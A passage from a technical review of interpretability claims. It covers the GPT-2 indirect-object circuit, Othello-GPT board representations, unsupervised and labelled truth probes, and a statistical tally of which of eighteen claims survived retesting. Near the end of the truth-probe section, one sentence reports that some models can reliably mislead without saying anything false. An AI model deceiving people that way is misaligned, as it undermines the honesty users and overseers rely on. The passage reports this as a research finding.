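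Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit. Their score F is the average log ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John", or of the corresponding names in other prompts. For the full model, F is 3.56, so the right name is typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. For the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the feed-forward layers alone. They applied three criteria:

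- Faithfulness: the circuit should score about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.
- Completeness: the two should also stay close when both lose the same set of heads, whichever set that is.
- Minimality: each head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's F.

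The completeness criterion is meant to catch duplicates that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model contains two copies of a circuit and either is sufficient. An explanation that includes only one copy looks perfectly faithful. Removing that copy from both the explanation and the model leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works using the other copy.

The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found some with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, and reported that the circuit had failed the hardest test. Judged on faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads would have seemed the better explanation. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, less than the full circuit's, but it was much easier to show that it was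 incomplete.

### Scores, errors and changed prompts

The faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the heads outside the circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published circuit with three kinds of replacement. In their version of the score, an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model 1. They also measured how often the circuit makes the same choice between the two names as the model:

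| Replacement values | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over many prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from one other prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants fitted to the model's output | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The first row alone suggests that the circuit is nearly complete, while the second suggests that a third of the effect is missing. Neither number is definitive, because averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a certain word is a name, while values from another prompt add information about the wrong names.

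The last column shows a different problem. GPT-2 small rarely chooses the wrong name, but when it does, the circuit usually chooses the right one. Zhang and colleagues made 63 additions to the circuit, restoring some of the omitted heads at selected positions. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Heads outside the published circuit are therefore responsible for many of the model's mistakes, so the circuit explains the model's correct answers much better than its errors.

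Changing the prompts gave mixed support. If the model detects the subject by its repetition, then repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day, just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. They had used the circuit to predict this behaviour correctly, though they admit that someone could have thought of the test without it. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

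Sampling error adds further uncertainty. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines claims that some set of at most k heads is enough to succeed in more than 90% of cases. Researchers usually score the candidate sets on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point too low, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, partly because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The paper introduces a sequential test that limits such errors, and the test accepted no false claim of this kind in 3,600 trials on language models.

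### Backup heads and dormant pathways

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, then affected the output directly. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout in training, which favors models that still work when parts are missing.

Such self-repair makes ablation hard to interpret, because a component may be important even if removing it changes little. But a small drop doesn't always mean that another component has taken over. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score, the negative heads subtract 1 and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3. Removing the name movers should leave 0. If the negative heads also stop subtracting because there is no longer a strong prediction to oppose, the score is 1, although no head has started doing anything new. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026)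 examines whether opposing components like these can create the appearance of self-repair, using the indirect-object circuit as a test case.

Patching can mislead in the opposite way, by making an unused pathway look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mentioned earlier in connection with fact editing, describes how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole hidden state. Take a state with two numbers. The first depends on the prompt, but no later component uses it. The second affects the output, but is always 0 in normal operation:

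| | First number (unused) | Second number (affects the output) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, whole state patched from prompt 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, only the direction (1, 1) patched | 0 | −1 |

Patching the whole state has no effect on the output, which is the correct result. Patching along the diagonal moves the second number to a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes. Someone who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the model stores the relevant information along that diagonal. In real models it is harder to tell whether a direction is normally unused, since one that hardly varies on one set of prompts may be in regular use on others.

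Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads, so their main results don't have this weakness. It is a greater concern for studies of small subspaces. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extracted a few directions from each of six models, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. Flipping these directions reversed the choice of name in every model. Removing them from the GPT-2 models also left those models almost at chance in telling the right name from the wrong one. The two results together are more convincing than the flip alone.

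### Other circuits and other seeds

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the indirect-object task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both gave the right name every time.

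Chen and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues had already examined, for simple models, whether a behaviour has a unique explanation. A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on, for example, could be checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both procedures give the same answer for every input, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the network uses.

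Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 supports many mechanisms for the task at once as part of its normal operation, but their figures leave room for doubt. When they kept everything except the first set, accuracy was only 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is inactive. If the latter, the result shows what GPT-2 could do with those connections alone, which may differ from what it does when the whole model is active. The experiment is still strong evidence against calling any circuit "the" mechanism just because it performs the task.

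The circuit also varies between models. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the names. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 to do the same job in two models. It is fairer to compare what the heads do, or how many the task requires.

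He and colleagues made such a comparison using GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in their random seed. They took pairs of prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of some heads at the last word from one prompt to the other. In GPT-2 small, they needed three heads to switch the answer in more than 90% of cases. In each of the other five, two were enough. At a threshold of 95%, the number differed even among those five, and in one model it went from two to three and back during the second half of training. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. (These counts cover only the heads that carry the answer at the last word, so they don't conflict with a full circuit of 26.)

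Later work narrowed the claim that the circuit found by Wang and colleagues explains how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object. The heads they identified account for most of the behavior on prompts like theirs when the model answers correctly, and their account of the steps led to a correct prediction about altered prompts. But the circuit leaves out heads that cause many of the errors, and it has not held up under testing as complete or unique. Models trained with other seeds can reach the same accuracy with a different number of heads.

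## Retests of board-state and truth probes

In 2022, two groups used probes to look for more than grammar. One reported that a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. The other presented a way to find out what a language model believes without giving the probe any correct answers. In this literature, a belief is information in the model's hidden states about whether a statement is true, which may differ from what the model writes.

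### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips every straight line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so legality depends on how earlier moves changed the colours on the board.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and the training data contained no board and no rules. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate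 of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Accuracy at the best layer, in percent, was:

| Probe | Model trained on random games | Model trained on championship games | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 79.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Nonlinear | 98.3 | 90.6 | 74.6 |

Training the model on random games raised the linear probe's accuracy by about 6 points and the nonlinear probe's by almost 24. The nonlinear probe's own learning does not explain its larger gain, since it hardly beat the linear probe on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

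To test whether the model uses this information, they picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the hidden state x in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the gap between the probe's output and the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth on. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edit's success even on these boards is strong evidence that the model uses the encoded board.

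### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is linear after all. The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white.

A hypothetical hidden state with two numbers shows why this matters. The first number is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

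| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Hidden state | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | (1, 1) | black |
| Black | Opponent | (−1, 1) | white |
| White | Player to move | (1, −1) | white |
| White | Opponent | (−1, −1) | black |

The first number alone separates "mine" from "theirs". But on a graph of both numbers, the black discs are at opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two, so no straight line separates the colours. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, even though the hidden state contains enough information to determine it. A nonlinear probe can succeed by combining the two numbers.

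On the real model, linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for colour reached 75.0%. Editing the board also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add the probe's direction for the desired state to the hidden state at each layer, with no search. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed one. They also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves, which fits the idea that the model records discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than by colour.

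Their result overturned Li and colleagues' conclusion about nonlinearity but strengthened the main claim. It also means that a linear probe may score poorly only because researchers chose the wrong labels.

### Local rules and coherent boards

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does not explain all of its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

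Part of the computation consists of rules for particular squares. One early-layer neuron activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule does not depend on whose discs were there before, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) searched for more such neurons by fitting small decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well.

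Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons whose rules made a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when the same move was legal because of a different pattern. The neurons therefore help predict the moves their rules describe, but the model can usually predict those moves in other ways.

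Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a language model has a coherent model of the game. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would name a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

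Vafa and colleagues used stricter tests that compare longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and the right different ones when the positions differ. They also trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It almost always chose a valid next turn, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs included physically impossible streets, and its routes failed when they introduced detours.

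*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in experiments by Vafa and colleagues, an Othello model trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Li and colleagues had likewise found lower probe accuracy for championship games. Random play covers many more kinds of position, so a model gains more from tracking the board exactly.

Other architectures also learn the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests a sensible reading of the mixed evidence: a network can have a world model that explains only part of what it does.

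The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation has held up. Two different ways of editing the representation changed the model's moves as predicted. The model computes the board at least partly through many local rules, which does not contradict the original claim because that claim did not cover how the board is computed.

### Finding beliefs without labels

Training a probe for truth normally requires statements that people have labelled true or false, which is a problem if the goal is to check a model on questions people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way.

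Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-no questions and answers each one both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's hidden state for each version and subtracts the average over all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then turns the two hidden states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimises

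loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Here are some examples:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
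| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows show that a probe with every answer reversed gets the same loss as a perfect one. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues saw this as a first step toward finding out what a model represents as true when its output is false.

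### Banana or shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Take any yes-no property h of a question, where h is 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

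min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h. A second theorem shows that any realistic probe, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss (Farquhar and colleagues first corrected a slight asymmetry in the formula).

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and used contrast-consistent search to classify each review as positive or negative. The method did well with ordinary prompts. Then they added one word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, and accuracy fell to 50%, no better than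 guessing. They had trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many of these sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead.

The probes also failed when the prompt included someone's opinion, which is more common in real prompts than a final "Banana". When a sentence in the prompt said whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

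They also compared contrast-consistent search with a standard method that finds the main direction in which the paired hidden states differ. The two made similar predictions, so the consistency requirement probably contributes little. Both methods seem to pick up whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair contrast-consistent search, also acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

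### Truth directions from labelled statements

Truth probes trained on labelled statements can also fail to generalise. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the hidden states of a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using labelled statements about animals, cities, inventions and other topics. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Accuracy fell to 37–41% when the test statements contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. They report that contrast-consistent search also failed to generalise in basic ways.

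Accuracy well below 50% means that the probe detects something whose link to truth reverses when "not" appears. This could be, for example, how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Earth" and "sun" are closely associated whether or not the sentence says that one orbits the other.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to remove such confusions by training on simple statements together with their opposites, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". Their preferred probe direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

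θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words in the larger Llama 2 models. To test use, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's "true" or "false" verdict moved. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. For probes trained on cities and tested on Spanish words in the 13-billion-parameter model, the results were:

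| Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary labelled probe (logistic regression) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |

All three classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

Marks and Tegmark point out that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". It is harder to explain why adding a direction trained to tell likely from unlikely text moved the verdict from false to true by 0.70, even though that direction was a poor guide to truth on some datasets. Their truth direction may therefore combine truth with related properties. Detecting false statements is also different from detecting deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

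The claim that contrast-consistent search finds what a model believes did not survive later scrutiny. The method can find something close to truth in clean datasets where little else varies, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. But checking whether it has done so requires labels, and the method was meant to work without them. Its failure leaves open whether models encode truth in a form that other methods can find.

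### What the text alone gives away

Even a probe with the right labels may succeed because the text reveals the answer. Control tasks measure what a probe can memorise. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured what a classifier can learn from the input without any language model, and placed each probe score on a scale with two reference points:

- The floor is the best score achievable from a limited description of the input, such as the letter combinations in a place name.
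- The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input.
- The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A linear probe on the largest Llama 2 model predicts the coordinates of places around the world with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Predictions from spelling alone score 0.61. The probe's improvement over spelling is therefore 77% of the largest improvement possible, (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61).

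The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall when the data become less informative. Garg trained a small transformer to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested it on noisier ones. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom stayed about the same, at 78% and then 82%, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the model failed.

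Garg applied the method to four published sets of probes. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the others Garg could not estimate it and also used 1. If the true ceiling is lower, U comes out too small, while a better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce U. The shares are therefore approximate. The main results were as follows, with accuracy for Othello, truth and age, and the share of variation explained for places:

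| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Same, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
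| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Age of a chatbot's user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |

The Othello floor uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips, which change a disc's colour. The linear probe for colour does worse than this floor, so its 74% is no evidence that the model tracks flips. Adding the hidden states to the placement information did not improve a linear probe's accuracy on colour, but it added 18 percentage points when the labels were "mine" and "theirs". This supports the relative code that Nanda and colleagues found and shows that the hidden states capture flips, the difficult part of the game. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, so the shares for Othello are probably too low.

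The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A baseline that used only the move number and the square's position scored 0.62, and the same linear probe for colour appears to achieve 33% of the possible improvement over that score.

In most of Marks and Tegmark's true/false datasets, a classifier given only the text of the statements predicted the labels little better than chance. But its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons, so a probe trained and tested on one of those sets shows almost nothing about the model. Transfer to another topic is better evidence. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier was at chance, while the probes reached 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99.

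Training on only one kind of statement gave much worse results. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements had an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because it had learned which numbers make "larger than" statements true. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it had probably learned much the same thing. The probe on the largest model scored 0.55. These results fit what Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation, and they support training probes on statements together with their opposites.

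Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used probes to report that Llama 2 represents where places are. Many place names contain clues to their location, such as a state. The probes still did far better than spelling could explain for the world and for the United States. In New York City, where names often contain boroughs or street numbers, the probes did little or no better than spelling (0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest, compared with 0.33 for spelling alone). The New York scores therefore can't show that the model represents where places in the city are.

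The last retest concerned probes by Yida Chen and colleagues, which predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of a Llama 2 chatbot. The published accuracies were 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and no probe was clearly more accurate than the text classifier for the same attribute. The conversations were synthetic, with language models playing users who had a given attribute, so the text contained many clues to it. Some came from the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama 2, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with enough data. The chatbot may still represent its users' attributes, but testing that would require conversations whose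 wording does not reveal them.

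## How many claims survived, and what rate that supports

Six of the eighteen claims held, three failed, and nine survive only in a weaker form. The verdicts in the table are judgments made for this report, and another scorer could reasonably change several of them. Three claims came from common practice rather than a single paper, so the table gives the year they were first challenged, in the form "by 2019".

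| Claim | Year | Level | Tests it faced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states carry part of speech | 2018 | presence | random labels, untrained networks, fewer training examples | held |
| Hidden states encode whole parse trees | 2019 | presence | word-order baseline, untrained networks, nonsense words, newer models | narrowed |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model believes | 2022 | presence | mathematical proof, distracting words in prompts | failed |
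| Models use whatever a probe can read | by 2020 | use | tasks that make a property useless, erasure | failed |
| An internal signal for number drives verb agreement | 2019 | use | erasure, reversal, other seeds and models | held |
| Attention weights explain predictions | by 2019 | use | altered weights, models trained to mislead | narrowed |
| Most attention heads can go with little loss | 2019 | use | removal in bulk, better choice of heads | narrowed |
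| Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it | 2022 | use | new labels, edits, text-only baseline, other architectures | held |
| Particular heads follow particular grammatical relations | 2019 | location | word-position baseline, random network, other models | held |
| BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline | 2019 | location | recalculation, other sentence lengths, probe seeds, newer models | narrowed |
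| A neuron's top examples reveal its concept | by 2021 | location | other text collections, random directions | failed |
| A few neurons hold each fact | 2021 | location | editing, the same method applied to grammar | narrowed |
| Causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and so where to edit it | 2022 | location | fact-by-fact editing, other models | narrowed |
| Attending to separators lets a head do nothing | 2019 | mechanism | lengths of the vectors that heads move | held |
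| Feed-forward layers work as key-value memories | 2020 | mechanism | comparison of single neurons with the whole layer | narrowed |
| Induction heads complete repeated patterns | 2022 | mechanism | ablation, other models | held |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | 2022 | mechanism | ablation that spares a rival kind of head, altered training | narrowed |
| A circuit of 26 heads explains how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object | 2022 | mechanism | other replacement values, altered prompts, rival circuits, other seeds | narrowed |

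The counts by level are:

| Level | Held | Narrowed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Location | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mechanism | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 |

None of the five mechanism claims failed, even though such claims need the most evidence. Location claims did worst, with only one of five holding as stated. This fits a complaint by Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and treat its location as an explanation. But with three to five claims per level, one changed verdict could alter the ranking.

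### From counts to a rate

Of the 18 claims, 6 (33%) held as stated and another 9 held in a narrower form, so 15 (83%) survived at least in part. The 33% rate is more useful to a reader who plans to rely on a new claim exactly as stated, and the 83% rate to one who only wants to know whether the claim is at least partly true.

Eighteen cases are too few to treat either percentage as precise. A standard estimate for k survivors among n claims is

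rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate assumes that, before any results are known, every survival rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary failure to the data, which keeps small samples from giving estimates of 0 or 1. The same assumption gives a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability.

For example, the original evidence for eight of the claims included an intervention, such as an ablation or an edit: those about verb agreement, removable heads, knowledge neurons, causal tracing, Othello-GPT and the indirect-object circuit, and the two about induction heads. Three of the eight held, so the estimate is 4/10, or 0.40, with a range of about 0.14 to 0.70.

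| Claims | Survivors | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, narrowed counts as failure | 6 of 18 | 0.35 | 0.16–0.57 |
| All, narrowed counts as survival | 15 of 18 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.94 |
| With an original intervention, strict count | 3 of 8 | 0.40 | 0.14–0.70 |
| Without one, strict count | 3 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.11–0.61 |

All three claims that failed were among the ten first made without an intervention. Interventions may therefore help rule out the worst claims, but the share of claims that held as stated was nearly the same with or without them.

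Such a rate is only a starting point for a new claim, and further tests should move it. Let p be the starting probability, t the share of true claims that pass a test, and f the share of false claims that pass it. After a pass, the probability becomes

p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose true claims pass a test 90% of the time and false ones pass 30% of the time. If a claim starts with a 0.40 probability of being true, passing raises that to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 0.67. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 0.86. Failing the first test would instead lower it from 0.40 to 0.09.

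These pass rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, give a real case in which passing changes the probability much more than failing. A finding in experimental economics that just reaches significance (p = 0.05) leaves a 0.16 probability that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 0.02, but a failed one raises it only to 0.21. Their figures imply that such a replication succeeds about 30% of the time when the effect is not close to zero, and about 3% of the time when it is. A failed replication is weak evidence against an effect because most replications of real effects fail too.

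Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because backup heads can compensate for its removal, as in GPT-2 small. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weaker evidence against a claim that a component matters than a failure on a test that true claims nearly always pass.

### Why claims fell short

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

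- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the model badly.
- Several explanations: incompatible accounts fit the evidence equally well.
- Mismatch: the researchers measured something other than what they claimed.

Most of the twelve claims that failed or needed narrowing had more than one of these problems. The table lists the one that seems to have weakened each claim the most.

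| Claim | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whole parse trees | poor fit | the linear projection misses many long and deep links |
| Contrast-consistent search | several explanations | any yes-no property can reach the lowest loss |
| Models use whatever a probe can read | mismatch | a probe measures presence |
| Attention weights as explanations | several explanations | very different weights can give the same predictions |
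| Removable heads | mismatch | removing one head at a time does not show that most can go together |
| Classical pipeline | mismatch | the expected layer partly measures how spread out the gains are |
| A neuron's top examples | estimation error | the apparent concept changes with the text collection |
| Knowledge neurons | mismatch | the method finds influence on a word's probability, for grammar as well as facts |
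| Causal tracing | mismatch | a strong tracing effect does not show where an edit works best |
| Key-value memories | poor fit | a layer's top word is usually not the top word of any one neuron |
| Induction heads and in-context learning | mismatch | predicting late tokens better differs from learning a task from examples |
| Indirect-object circuit | several explanations | another set of connections, with little overlap, also gives the right names |

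Mismatch accounts for six claims, several explanations for three, poor fit for two and estimation error for one. But mismatch and several explanations are hard to separate. The table classes causal tracing as mismatch, following Hase and colleagues, who think that tracing and editing answer different questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on redundancy. The effect of restoring a hidden state has a single right answer, but the location of the mechanism may not, because several pathways can each be sufficient. Vilas and colleagues suggest a third reading, that predictions about editing the feed-forward layers were likely to go wrong because nobody had worked out step by step what those layers do. If tracing, knowledge neurons and removable heads moved to "several explanations", that would become the most common problem.

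Collecting more of the same data cannot settle which of several explanations is right. The paper illustrates this with a tiny model. It copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal values A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit that keeps only A, with B blanked to 0, always gives the right output, and so does one that keeps only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally small. Setting the internal values directly does:

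| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both values matches the model in every column. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

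So most of the twelve claims would probably have failed even with larger samples. This tally may still understate how common estimation error is, because few of the retests trained the model again with new seeds, which takes a lot of compute.

### How the rate could mislead

The eighteen claims are not a random sample of early findings. Researchers probably retest famous claims more often, because more people read them and build on them, and they may also retest claims they doubt more often. Retesting famous claims could raise or lower the survival rate, since a claim can become famous for strong evidence or for being surprising. Retesting doubtful claims would make the field look worse than it is. If half of all claims were sound, and researchers retested unsound claims twice as often as sound ones, only a third of the retested claims would be sound, the same share as in the strict count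 here. We don't know how strong these habits are in interpretability.

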